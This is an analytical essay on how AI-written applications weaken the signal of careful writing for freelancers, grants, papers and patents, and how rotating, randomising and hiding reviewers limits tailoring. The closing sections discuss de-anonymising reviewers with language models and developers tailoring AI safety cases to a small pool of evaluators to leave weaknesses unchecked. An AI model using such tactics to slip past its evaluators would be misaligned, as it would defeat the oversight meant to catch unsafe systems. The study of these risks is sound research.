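Careful writing helps a reviewer pick out strong applicants only as long as weak ones find it hard to imitate. *Making Talk Cheap* looks for this effect on Freelancer.com, where employers post one-off jobs and workers reply with a price and a short written proposal. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. A language model graded a large share of the proposals on nine questions, such as whether the worker had read the job description and understood its goal. The answers were combined into a score from 0 to 18, with tailoring to the job counting twice as much as general quality.

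Before ChatGPT, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by about $26. From late March 2024, the equivalent price cut was $11 to $15. The value of each point fell even more, because scores had also spread out and a standard deviation covered more points. Among applications that employers probably looked at, one extra point was equivalent to a price cut of about $9.20 before and $3.30 after.

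Tailored writing also stopped being a reliable sign of effort. Workers who spent longer on a proposal used to write more tailored ones and were more likely to complete the job successfully. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, those that took longer scored lower.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the launch of that tool in April 2023, using more than five million cover letters for programming and marketing jobs. Employers could not see who had used it. After the launch, the correlation between how closely a letter matched the job and whether the employer contacted the worker fell by 52%. The drop began in the first month and was larger among employers who had hired recently. The correlation between employers' replies and workers' reputation scores rose by 22%. Employers seem to have noticed that the letters had become less informative and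 relied more on reputation scores, which AI could not write for the applicant.

It is much less clear that employers ended up hiring worse workers. *Making Talk Cheap* estimates that the most able fifth of workers would get 19% fewer jobs and the least able fifth 14% more, but this estimate comes from a simulation in which writing carries no information. In the actual data, the job completion rate after ChatGPT's release was 99% of its earlier level. Cui and colleagues likewise found no change in overall hiring, completion or wages. Employers may have made up for the lost signal with reputation scores and private messages, or AI may have helped weaker workers finish the jobs.

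Something similar has happened to scientific papers. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review). They measured writing complexity by sentence and word length. Among papers without signs of AI use, more complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. Among AI-assisted papers, it went with a lower chance. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024 showed the same reversal.

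If AI had only made complex writing easy for everyone, the relationship would have disappeared. The reversal suggests that people who wrote weak papers used AI most heavily. But the software identified AI use from word patterns in abstracts, so it would have missed people who edited the output well. The papers it flagged may come disproportionately from careless users, whose work would probably have done badly anyway.

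Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) give a reason not to blame AI for every change in how papers read. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, they tracked 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 and found that most trends were already under way before 2022 and continued after it. Computer science papers, for example, had been adopting the same standard sections for years. In biomedicine, most of the apparent convergence on fewer topics came from standard text about licences and authors' roles. These averages show that papers were becoming more alike before AI could write them, but not whether a reviewer can still tell a good paper from a bad one.

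Bulla and Mikula report in *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery* that only about 5% of grant proposals to the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships now score below the quality threshold of 70 out of 100, down from about 20%. According to NKS MSC's *Auswertung des Bewerbungsaufrufs HE-MSCA-Postdoctoral Fellowships (PF)-2025*, 15,836 proposals passed the threshold in the 2025 round and 1,610 were in line for funding. European Commission figures show that 51% of proposals in the main physics ranking scored at least 90, and that the cut-off for funding was 97. With so many scores this close together, a difference of one or two points between evaluators can decide whether a proposal is funded.

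Bulla and Mikula connect the bunching of scores with the spread of language models, but the timing fits this only loosely. Munger points out in *Jubilee for Dysfunctional Institutions* that the scores were very stable from 2018 to 2024 and then jumped in 2025. ChatGPT had been available since late 2022, so a gradual rise would have fit better. The 2025 round also attracted many more applicants, some of whom may have been stronger, and evaluators may have used AI themselves. The Commission could test these explanations by mixing some proposals from 2022 into a current round. If today's evaluators also gave the old proposals high scores, the change would be in the scoring rather than the proposals.

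### Rising numbers of submissions

AI saves the applicant time, but someone still has to judge what the applicant sends. Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) describes an analysis of 12 funders by the Research on Research Institute, in which applications rose by an average of 57% between 2022 and 2025. These are some of the largest recent increases:

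| Programme | Earlier | Latest | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Research Council (ERC) Starting Grants | 4,807 (2026 call) | 7,710 (2027 call) | 60% |
| ERC Advanced Grants | 2,534 (2024) | 3,458 (2026) | 37% |
| Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships | 10,360 (2024) | 17,058 (2025) | 65% |
| Papers at ICLR | 7,405 (2024) | Over 19,000 (2026) | Over 156% |

Each of these has other causes besides AI. The ERC's Starting Grants are for early-career researchers, and applicants used to need a doctorate finished two to seven years earlier. Research POP's *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60% as Projected Success Rate Falls* (2026) explains that the ERC now accepts anyone up to ten years after the doctorate, which doubles the window from five years to ten. If people applied at the same rate in every year of their early careers, this change alone would have doubled the number of applications,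 so it could in principle explain the whole rise.

Advanced Grants are a useful comparison because they go to established researchers and the wider window does not affect them. Applications for them rose by only 3.9% in the latest call, although they had risen by about 31% in the one before (ERC, 2026). Senior researchers can also use AI, so if it were the main reason for the 60% rise in Starting Grant applications, one would expect a larger rise in Advanced Grant applications.

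Marie Skłodowska-Curie applications jumped while the EU was inviting researchers to leave the United States, which had cut science funding and tightened immigration. Science|Business' *Success rates for Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions are set to dip below 10%* gives this as the likely reason. In Britain, applications to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder, almost doubled between 2017–18 and 2024–25, according to Naddaf (2025). ChatGPT was released more than halfway through that period.

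Falling success rates are an even less reliable measure of AI's effect, because they also depend on how much money is available for new grants. Daily Baltic's *ERC starter grant success rate set to fall below 5%* (2026) reports that the ERC will award 373 Starting Grants, down from 421. With the previous year's number of applications, this cut would have lowered the success rate from 8.8% to 7.8%. The extra applications account for the rest of the fall, to 4.8%. *Understanding and Modeling NIH Research Grant Success Rates* (Berg, 2026) discusses the NIH's move towards paying for several years of a grant at the start. This leaves an agency less money for new grants that year, which can lower the success rate even if applications don't increase.

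It is hard to tell how much of ICLR's growth is due to AI tools, because ICLR is an AI conference and interest in AI has soared. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) gives figures that imply submissions grew about 60% a year between 2024 and 2026. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separately counts 489 submissions in 2017 and 3,325 in 2022, a rise of 47% a year before ChatGPT was available. But growth had slowed to 12% by the end of that period. AI tools could account for a small part of the recent increase or most of it, depending on which earlier rate is taken as normal.

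Kusumegi and colleagues come closest to measuring how much of the increase is due to AI. They measured how authors' preprint output changed after their first AI-assisted preprint, relative to similar authors who showed no sign of using AI. Output rose by 36% on arXiv, which covers mostly physics, mathematics and computer science, by 53% on a biology archive, and by 60% on a social science archive. If half of all authors adopted AI and each posted 36% more, the total would rise by 18%. That would be a large increase for reviewers to absorb, but much smaller than the increases in the table.

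Even this estimate may be too high. Authors who are about to post several papers have more chances to trigger the detector, so a productive spell could look like the result of adopting AI. On the other hand, the data end in June 2024, and later models can do far more of the work than the tools those authors used.

It is also uncertain whether reviewers can cope. In April 2026, ERC President Maria Leptin wrote in *ERC President explains stricter application measures amid rising demand for funding* that the growth was putting increasing pressure on reviewers and staff. Reviewers told Science|Business that they felt the strain but were not at breaking point, although some panels had received more than 250 proposals in a round. If those interviews followed the 2025 surge, as the article describes, they came before the latest jump in Starting Grant applications. Reviewers can also cope by reading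 each proposal less carefully, which a count of completed reviews would not show.

### AI on both sides

Overloaded reviewers have an obvious reason to use AI themselves. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that at least 15.8% of reviews at ICLR 2024 were AI-assisted. Two years later, a detector used in Baumann and colleagues' analysis labelled 21% of reviews as fully AI-generated. These figures can't be used to calculate a growth rate, because the first is a minimum that includes partial help and the second counts only reviews that seem to be written entirely by AI.

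AI-assisted reviews also differ in content. Wu and colleagues sorted the sentences of reviews from two large AI conferences by topic and found that AI-assisted reviews devoted more space to summarising the paper and less to its originality. If that reflects what the reviewers focused on, a well-presented but unoriginal paper would face fewer objections. But reviewers who turn to AI may already know less about the subject, in which case they would have had less to say about originality even without it.

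At least one funding programme has let AI reject proposals. In a UKRI-funded cybersecurity call, AI removed half of the applications before any human read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reports that after a backlash, CRANE, the programme that ran the call, promised to reassess all the rejected proposals.

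*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Yusuf, 2026) gives an idea of what such a filter might miss. Six small models scored 2,267 British grant applications. The best model's rankings correlated at 0.26 with the human reviewers' average scores and at 0.19 with individual reviewers' scores, compared with 0.24 between pairs of reviewers. By that standard, the model was almost as good as an extra reviewer, mainly because reviewers agree so little.

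Yusuf suggests that AI scores might help identify the weakest proposals for early rejection. Rejecting half is riskier because, if scores follow a bell curve, a filter with a correlation of 0.26 with human reviewers' scores would discard nearly a third of the proposals in those reviewers' top tenth. CRANE's system may be better, since stronger models exist than the six Yusuf tested. Anyone can also download those six, so if a funder used one of them, applicants could score their drafts with the same filter before submitting.

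The firm Goodwin has suggested that applicants' and examiners' AI might eventually negotiate patent claims directly, though it wrote in 2025 that full negotiation of this kind was not yet mainstream. It is unclear whether the two sides would cooperate or compete, because the applicant wants the broadest patent it can get. At the time, the USPTO had just announced a more modest trial, in which up to 1,600 applicants would receive the results of an automated search for earlier inventions before an examiner looked at their case. An applicant can use these results to give up a claim that was never valid, or to reword the claim so that the search no longer finds the closest match.

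Companies adapted to machine readers well before language models. In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (2020), Cao, Jiang and colleagues used download records to identify the US companies whose financial reports attracted the most automated readers. Companies that expected many such readers made their reports easier for software to process. In 2011, two finance researchers published a list of words that signal bad news in financial reports, and investors' software began to use it. Companies that expected many automated readers then used fewer of the listed words. Replacing a listed word improves the score that software gives a report without improving the company's results.

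There is less evidence that AI use by submitters and reviewers has changed which submissions succeed. In the ICML experiment, scores and decisions stayed nearly the same when reviewers were allowed limited AI help. The danger is greatest where software makes the decision alone, as in the cybersecurity call, because no person reviews the texts it accepts.

### Who gains from cheaper help

Expert advice used to be expensive, but language models now provide some of it cheaply. Goodwin estimates that even a straightforward patent application often costs $10,000 to $20,000, and expects AI to lower that cost for start-ups and independent inventors. Researchers who write in a second language seem to have gained the most so far. In Kusumegi and colleagues' data, scholars with Asian names at Asian institutions posted 43% to 89% more preprints after adopting AI, depending on the archive. For scholars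 with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries, the increase was 24% to 46%.

These authors posted more papers, but the data do not show that reviewers accepted a larger share of them. Names are also a rough guide to someone's first language. Still, Cui and colleagues found a similar pattern on Freelancer.com, where the AI tool improved tailoring most for workers whose earlier letters had been the least tailored.

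Newcomers may lose some of this advantage when gatekeepers adjust. A worker with no record on the platform can now write as good a letter as anyone, but employers give more weight to records. *Making Talk Cheap* shows that workers with no previous hires sent 21% of applications after ChatGPT, up from 13%, while the average number of applicants per job more than doubled. Kusumegi and colleagues expect a similar reaction in science. Editors may rely more on the author's reputation and university if they can no longer judge by the writing. A talented researcher at an unknown institution could then have a harder time getting papers read, even if the papers are better than before.

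Applicants can also pay for an advantage. Freelancer.com offered its AI tool only to members paying at least $8.95 a month. Access raised the chance of a reply from an employer by 5.2%, although Cui and colleagues warn that this estimate is not robust. Goodwin suggests that rich companies could flood the patent office with AI-written applications in the hope that some succeed. If an application costs $500 in AI and fees and has a 5% chance of producing a patent worth $20,000, the average profit is $500 per application. A company with enough cash would file thousands, while an inventor who could afford only one would probably get nothing.

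Models of individual reviewers are likely to give well-funded applicants a bigger advantage than general drafting tools do. A chatbot works equally well for anyone who can describe their project, but a reviewer model needs records of that reviewer's past decisions, which are often expensive or private. No field study has yet compared the success of applicants who have such records with that of similar applicants who don't.

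### From general drafting to predicting reviewers

The closest field evidence on tailoring submissions to a reviewing body's past decisions comes from research funding. Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* describes AI agents that learn from a funder's criteria and past winning bids. If many applicants used them, proposals would probably become more like those the funder already supports.

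Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*, found that US grant proposals with more signs of AI use were more similar to what the agency had funded the year before. They analysed confidential proposals, including unsuccessful ones, from two large universities to the NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF), as well as all public awards. To allow for differences in talent, they compared proposals by the same researcher. Among awards, distinctiveness was about five percentile points lower at the NSF and four at the NIH when AI use was high than when it was low.

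The similarity probably lies in the ideas as well as the wording. When Qian and colleagues had AI rewrite abstracts from 2021, before such tools were common, the abstracts' measured distinctiveness hardly changed. At the NIH, proposals with high AI use were about four percentage points more likely to be funded, while at the NSF there was no detectable difference. NIH panels may reward familiar ideas more than NSF panels do, or researchers may use AI more on their safer projects. Qian and colleagues do not claim that AI caused either result.

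This evidence is still about agencies, not individual reviewers. To separate the two kinds of tailoring, an institution could send a random sample of submissions to a second reviewer whom the applicant could not have predicted. Suppose applicants without a reviewer model persuade 60% of their assigned reviewers and 60% of the unexpected ones. If applicants with a model persuade 70% of each group, the tool has made their submissions more convincing in general. If they persuade 70% of the assigned reviewers but only 60% of the unexpected ones, the gain comes from fitting the submission to one person.

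### Have wrong approvals become more common?

Higher volume and weaker signals would not by themselves prove that institutions now approve more bad work. The available outcomes are mildly reassuring. Freelancers complete about as many jobs as before, and NIH grants with high AI use led to about 5% more publications in their first years, though not to more highly cited ones. But reviewers also approve publications, so publication counts are a poor check on whether reviewers are making more mistakes.

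A better test would follow older and newer approved submissions for the same length of time, long enough for their faults to appear. It would also need a random sample, unlike court rulings, which cover only the patents that someone considers worth litigating. If auditors who did not know the year of each decision checked about 3,800 approvals from before AI and 3,800 from after, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrong approvals from 10% to 12%.

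They would need to check rejected submissions as well, to tell whether a rise in the share of wrong approvals came from more bad submissions or from reviewers becoming easier to mislead. Suppose an institution receives 500 good submissions and 500 bad ones, and approves 80% of the good and 10% of the bad. Of its 450 approvals, 11% are wrong. If easier drafting doubles the number of bad submissions and reviewers stay just as accurate, 20% of approvals will be wrong. The share will also be 20% if the number of submissions stays the same but better-disguised flaws lead reviewers to approve 20% of the bad ones.

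## Rotating, randomly assigning and blinding reviewers

A model of a particular reviewer helps an applicant only if the applicant knows that this reviewer will judge the submission. Institutions can therefore make such models less useful by changing reviewers often, drawing them at random, hiding their names or restricting the records that vendors learn from. These measures do little against an applicant who tailors a submission to habits that all the reviewers share. Keeping applicants uncertain also does not always help the institution. In the earlier examples with hidden standards, the company's ignorance reduced unsafe approvals in one case and mostly blocked safe products in the other.

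Most of the evidence on rotating, randomly assigning and blinding reviewers predates applicants' use of AI to tailor submissions. It concerns factories that shopped for a lenient auditor, auditors who stayed with one client for years, and lawyers who picked their judge. How these measures would work against AI that models individual reviewers largely has to be inferred.

### Rotation

Rotation limits how long an applicant can use what it has learned about a reviewer. Suppose an applicant needs four submissions to find out what a reviewer never checks. If the reviewer stays for 20 submissions, the applicant can use that knowledge in 16 of them, or 80%. If the reviewer changes after every five, the applicant can use it in only one of the five, or 20%. In Pan and colleagues' model, where the sender starts with strong evidence and weakens it until the receiver refuses, the sender would start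 again with strong evidence for each new reviewer.

Rotation works only if the company has to learn about reviewers from its own cases. A patent attorney whose application moves to a new examiner can look up that examiner the same day. Rotation should therefore be most useful where decisions are private, as in financial auditing, and least useful where a vendor sells profiles of every reviewer.

Auditing is also where researchers have studied rotation most closely. US rules require the partner who leads a public company's audit to be replaced after five years, partly so that someone else takes a fresh look at the accounts. In *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, Gipper, Hail and Leuz studied the effects using data from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees US auditors. The sample covered 3,300 clients of the six largest audit firms and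 2,385 mandatory rotations between 2008 and 2014, according to CPA Practice Advisor.

On average, Gipper and colleagues found no evidence that audits got worse the longer a partner stayed, and little sign that a new partner's fresh look improved them. But after a handover, audit hours rose and fees fell, and both changes reversed over the new partner's term. The new partner probably needs the extra hours to learn the client's business.

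Audit quality did not fall over the five years, which suggests that clients rarely learned to satisfy their partner with weaker evidence, or that such learning had little effect. But the rotation rule may have helped keep quality up, because a partner who knows that a successor will soon go through the files has reason to be careful. The clients also had no AI that could read five years of correspondence and list what the partner never questioned.

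Audit firms ease the handover through "shadowing", in which the next lead partner works alongside the current one before taking over. This preserves expertise but also gives the client time to study the successor. The firm's manuals and much of its staff presumably stay the same, so a model trained on the firm's past questions would be outdated only in the parts specific to the old partner.

Changing the whole firm would disrupt such a model more. An earlier version of the research, *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017), reports that switches of audit firm and early changes of partner were more disruptive than mandatory rotations and more likely to affect audit quality. But these cases are harder to interpret because a company that changes its auditor early may already have had problems with its accounts.

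Rotation can also fail when the applicant picks the replacement. In Gujarat, India, plants with a high potential for pollution had to submit a yearly environmental audit, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the plants chose and paid their auditors, who could win business by being known as lenient. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared some of the auditors' pollution readings with repeat measurements by technicians, and found that 29% of the audit readings under this system falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit.

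### Random assignment

Duflo and colleagues then worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half of the plants, chosen at random, kept the old rules. The others had new ones for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Plants under the old rules paid about 24,000 on average, often less than it would have cost to take the measurements properly.
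- Technicians from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, a procedure known as back-checking.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also had emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of plants under the old rules. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

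The experiment cannot show how much of this was due to random assignment, because the plants got all the changes as a package. When pay began to depend on accuracy, the pollution that auditors reported jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to plants under the old rules. At plants under the old rules, audit firms that had recently had a back-check also reported more accurately. These findings suggest that pay and checking each had an effect of their own, although neither finding comes from a randomised comparison, and there is no similar evidence about random assignment.

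The experiment does show that the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors. Firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules.

Duflo and colleagues argue that random assignment, back-checks and adequate fees depend on one another. If plants can still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable despite the back-checks. If assignment is random but the fee is too low, the auditor cannot afford to take the measurements. India's Environment Audit Rules, issued in August 2025, provide for random assignment of auditors, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. By Duflo and colleagues' reasoning, random assignment might achieve much less without independent checks and adequate fees.

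The Gujarat result is also weak evidence about tailoring. Random assignment took away the plants' power to hire and dismiss their auditors, but patent applicants and drug companies never had that power over their reviewers. Random assignment would limit their tailoring only by hiding the reviewer's identity until the submission is written. An applicant who has to guess between two equally common types of reviewer gains nothing on average from tailoring if a wrong guess hurts as much as a right one helps.

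That protection ends when the applicant learns the reviewer's name. In patent examination, the first rejection letter names the examiner, and much of the argument comes after it. The office could randomly assign a new examiner to judge the reply, but that person would have to read the file from the beginning. If reading an application takes eight hours and judging a reply takes two, the total would rise from 10 hours to 18. Purely random assignment also doesn't account for expertise, whereas the USPTO now routes each application to the best-matched examiner available.

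Courts have long had rules to stop parties from choosing their judge. Some assign cases at random, as the Western District of Texas began to do in 2022 with patent cases filed in Waco. Others follow a fixed plan. Germany's constitution guarantees everyone their "lawful judge", and courts there decide before each year starts how to divide cases.

A fixed plan for assigning cases may let a party work out in advance who will hear its case. The plan is supposed to stop the party from influencing the assignment, but a party can sometimes change the facts the plan depends on. In a comment on Verfassungsblog's *France Criminalises Research on Judges* (2019), a reader described how asylum applicants could influence who would hear their case by choosing a district or swapping the order of their names. Patent attorneys do something similar when they reword an application to change its classification.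 Random assignment prevents this within a court, but a party that can choose between courts can still influence who hears its case, especially if one of the courts has only a single judge.

Random assignment also makes individual reviewers easier to model. When judges are randomly assigned many cases, one who rejects far more claims than a colleague is probably stricter, rather than having received weaker cases. Applicants don't know in advance which judge they will get, but once they learn the name, random assignment makes that judge's record more informative.

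### Withholding the record

In 2016, Michaël Benesty, a lawyer and machine-learning expert, published an analysis of French asylum decisions. Some judges had rejected almost every request, while others had rejected very few. The courts distributed the cases at random, which makes the differences compelling evidence of bias, according to Verfassungsblog. A website called SupraLegem let the public make similar comparisons.

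In March 2019, France made it a crime to reuse the identity of judges or court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict how they do their jobs. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a €300,000 fine. Terlier, Forteza and colleagues introduced the wording in *Amendement N° 1425* (2018), saying they wanted to prevent rankings that would present one judge as harsher than another. French courts still normally publish decisions with the judges' names (AHJUCAF, *Numérisation et anonymisation des arrêts*, 2025).

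The word "predict" covers reviewer models directly. In *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33*, one of SupraLegem's makers, who blogs as pommedeterresautee, recounts what judges' unions told the justice ministry before the ban. Several feared that profiles would encourage lawyers to shop for favourable courts and put pressure on individual judges. Another opposed hiding names on principle, saying judges should not hide. The blogger says SupraLegem began as a tool for finding lines of reasoning in tax cases, and that judges' names did not improve it. That is plausible for legal research, but a tool for tailoring arguments to a judge would need the judge's identity.

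Verfassungsblog argues that the ban is far too broad. It covers academic studies as well as commercial profiles, possibly even ordinary legal commentary that links a doctrine to a particular judge, and it stops the public from checking for bias. This is hard to avoid because scrutiny and tailoring can rely on the same figure. A lawyer can use the fact that a judge rejects almost all asylum claims to prepare a different argument, and a journalist can use it to ask why. French judges objected that statistics about named individuals would push them towards the average. That would be an improvement if the unusual judge is biased, but not if that judge is the one applying the law correctly.

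The ban probably hinders scrutiny more than tailoring. A study of bias must be published to be useful to the public, and publication makes the offence easy to prove, but a lawyer who privately asks a language model how a judge tends to rule leaves little evidence. Vendors can also analyse courts instead of individual judges. ABA Journal's *France bans publishing of judicial analytics and prompts criminal penalty* reports that one French company expected to do this. Such a profile reveals little about any one judge unless the court has only a few.

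Some judges want their names removed from published decisions. USM (2025), a French judges' union, says it asked parliament for this because it believes open publication puts court staff at growing risk. An article in a 2026 criminal justice bill would have hidden the names of judges, prosecutors and clerks, but in June the National Assembly voted to delete it before the bill went to a joint committee with the Senate. K/Bidi, Castor and colleagues (2026), in *Amendement N° 26*, argued that rich private companies could rebuild the missing data while citizens and independent researchers lost access. Houlié (2026), in *Amendement N° 6*, added that restricting the data could weaken the rights of the defence.

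If courts replaced each judge's name with a permanent code number, researchers could still measure how much judges differ, but a large law firm could work out which judge a code stood for. The firm knows who decided its own cases, so it could match one of them to a code and then read every other decision by the same judge. Removing the codes as well would make this much harder, but it would also prevent the research. Courts could instead give the full data to approved researchers under a duty of confidentiality, though the public would then have to trust the courts to approve researchers whose findings might embarrass the courts.

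### Hiding the reviewer

Most scientific journals and conferences never tell authors who reviewed their work. Hiding the reviewer's identity, unlike hiding the author's, directly blocks tailoring to an individual, because authors cannot look up a reviewer whose name they don't know. It also makes reviewers less accountable, because authors cannot point out a reviewer's conflict of interest and outsiders cannot notice that the same person is unfair year after year.

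Anonymity also depends on the software that stores the names. On 27 November 2025, ICLR's organisers learned of a bug in OpenReview, the website many AI conferences use for reviewing. The bug let outsiders find the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs, who oversee the reviews of each paper and recommend a decision. OpenReview fixed it within about an hour, but someone had already copied the details of more than 10,000 ICLR papers, 45% of the total. The next day, the organisers found that someone had identified reviewers in comments on 600 papers.

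ICLR reported that third parties had harassed reviewers and offered them bribes, and that there were signs of attempted collusion between authors and reviewers. The organisers stopped all discussion, restored the reviews to their pre-discussion state, and gave every paper a new area chair. This was in effect an emergency rotation, since the leaked list no longer showed which area chair to bribe. They decided against also replacing the reviewers because that would have created an unreasonable amount of work and disrupted other conferences.

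Some reviewers had presumably changed their scores because the authors had answered their objections well, and this response discarded those changes along with any improper ones. The new area chairs had to estimate what would have happened if the discussion had continued. In a later review of the process, ICLR reports that the relationship between reviewers' opinions and acceptance was similar to that of earlier years, and takes this as a sign that the approach worked. But such a comparison could easily miss a small number of decisions corrupted by the leak, since even 100 would be less than 1% of the 13,763 decisions.

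The names leaked too late for authors to tailor their papers, although they could have tailored their replies. The organisers instead reported bribery, threats and collusion, so hiding reviewers' names protects them from more than tailoring. The effect of a leak also depends on its timing. Reviewers at ACL Rolling Review, which also uses OpenReview, had finished nearly all their reviews when the names leaked, so its *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025) describes the effect as very minor.

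AI can now identify many reviewers from the text of a review, even when nobody leaks their names. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested this on 15,136 reviews from ICML 2020. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' identities had been public, so the models could not have memorized the answers. One member of the team had access to the reviews as a former programme chair of the conference, and he ran these tests himself so that his colleagues never saw them. Each model received the text of a single review, with no internet access and no list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person 55% of the time.

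An author trying to identify a reviewer would have more information, because ICML publishes a list of its reviewers. When Desai and colleagues gave the model the 3,672 names on that list, its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%. Some reviewers had opted out of the list, so the highest possible accuracy was 84%, and the model identified about nine in ten of the reviewers it could have.

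The risk is much greater for well-known researchers. The model identified who wrote 76% of the reviews by people it rated as very familiar, and none of those by people it rated as completely unfamiliar. Well-known reviewers also have the most papers and talks for a reviewer model to learn from.

Reviewers can get some of their anonymity back by having AI reword what they write. In a separate test with 398 reviews, rewording reduced two other models' accuracy in naming the writer from about 41% to 15%. Models could name the writer of only 1 to 4% of public reviews that a detector labelled as AI-written. A conference could reword every review automatically, but this might change the meaning of some criticisms. It could also make reviews more alike, and it would be harder to tell which reviewers had also let AI do the thinking.

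The model needs a review to identify a reviewer, so an author could use it when writing a reply but not a first submission. If a paper has three reviewers and the model has an independent 55% chance of identifying each, it has about a 91% chance of identifying at least one. Knowing a reviewer's name may add little for an honest author, because the review already contains the reviewer's objections, but it could help an author decide whose work to cite or which methods to praise.

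Archives of published reviews may be the larger danger to anonymity, because a vendor could use AI to sort them into profiles of named reviewers. ICLR publishes its reviews without the reviewers' names, and in 2026 it had 76,139 reviews by 18,054 people, or about four each. On public texts from several fields, Fable 5.2 identified the author correctly 87% of the time when its stated confidence was at least 25%. If that held for conference reviews, about one in eight reviews in a profile built from such answers would be by someone else. Such profiles might be accurate enough to sell, and they would supply the individual records that models of peer reviewers have lacked so far.

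### Hiding the applicant

Hiding the applicant's name from the reviewer is meant to prevent bias, such as favouring famous authors, but it doesn't stop an applicant from studying the reviewer. It may make tailoring more valuable, because a reviewer who cannot see the applicant's record must rely more on the text. Employers on Freelancer.com gave more weight to reputation scores after AI made cover letters less informative, but a reviewer who doesn't know who the applicant is can't do this.

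This kind of blinding is also getting weaker. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave language models a paper's title and abstract and the names of five researchers who worked on similar topics, one of whom was an author. Qwen2.5-72B, now an old model, ranked the author first 42% of the time. Twenty graduate researchers, who judged five papers each, did so 11% of the time.

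The model did about twice as well as random guessing, which would be right 20% of the time. This is a fairer description than the paper's claim of a nearly fourfold improvement, which compares the model with human participants who did worse than chance. The task became much easier when the other four candidates came from unrelated fields, which shows how much the model relied on subject matter.

Newer models can identify authors without a list of candidates. Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2 could name at least one author of 46% of recent papers on language technology. Much of this ability comes from associating researchers with topics. In a smaller test with 34 papers, Opus 5.5 was given only the title and abstract and asked to name two researchers who worked on the problem. At least one was an author of the paper 53% of the time. Given the full text and asked who wrote it, the model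 was right 76% of the time. Removing names and disguising the style would therefore leave many authors identifiable.

Applicants may also want the reviewer to recognise them. A famous laboratory could mention its usual datasets and describe its problem in its usual terms, so that a curious reviewer could identify it with a chatbot. An unknown author cannot do this and might be at a disadvantage if reviewers assume that any paper the chatbot cannot attribute comes from someone unimportant.

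### Small pools

All these measures work better when an institution has many reviewers, but few people can evaluate the most advanced AI models. The evaluation unit at the EU's AI Office has only 36 staff. Suppose five of them are qualified to assess a certain kind of risk, and the office picks one at random for each report. After ten reports, a developer will have met on average 4.5 of the five. A developer that reports every three to six months would submit ten reports in two and a half to five years. With a pool of 100 evaluators, it would have met on average fewer than ten of them in that time.

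A developer that knows the habits of all five evaluators in a small pool can tailor its report to all of them at once. This can be good for safety, because the developer has to answer every question that any of them is likely to ask. But it could also leave unfixed any weakness that none of them checks for, whichever evaluator it is assigned. Suppose each evaluator routinely checks 40% of the possible weaknesses in a safety case, and their habits are unrelated. All five would then miss about 8% of the weaknesses. With 20 evaluators, there would be practically no weaknesses that everyone missed. Evaluators who trained together or use the same methods would have more gaps in common.

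Random assignment would still help with weaknesses that only some evaluators check. If two of the five always ask about a certain problem, a developer that hides it has a 40% chance of being assigned one of them. That may be enough to deter the developer if the penalty for concealment is severe. If the only consequence is a request to revise the report, the developer has little reason not to hide the problem.

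Hiding the evaluators' names from developers would be difficult. Evaluators often need access to confidential models, and METR sent Anthropic more than two dozen questions during one review. A developer would probably soon work out who they were, or could ask an AI to compare the wording of their questions with the published work of a few candidates. The ICML results suggest that this would be easier with a short list of candidates, although evaluators who have published little would be harder to identify. Hiding names also does little to prevent tailoring if an organisation's evaluators all use the same method, as audit partners do when they follow their firm's manual.

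Rotation takes up much of a small team's time because each newcomer has to learn how the developer's systems work. The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case took four person-months. If constant rotation added two more to each such review, the AI Office's evaluators could complete 72 a year instead of 108. The reviews would be less predictable, but a third of the cases would go unreviewed, and a developer would find it easier to get a weak case through with no review than with a predictable one.

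Replacing only part of a team would preserve some of its knowledge of the developer. A three-person team could keep two members and bring in one new person for each report. Some newcomers could come from nuclear or aviation safety, as Bloomfield did for the Google DeepMind review. They would know less about language models than the regular evaluators, but the developer would have had less chance to learn what they ask.

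## Checking evidence, limiting submissions and testing AI reviewers

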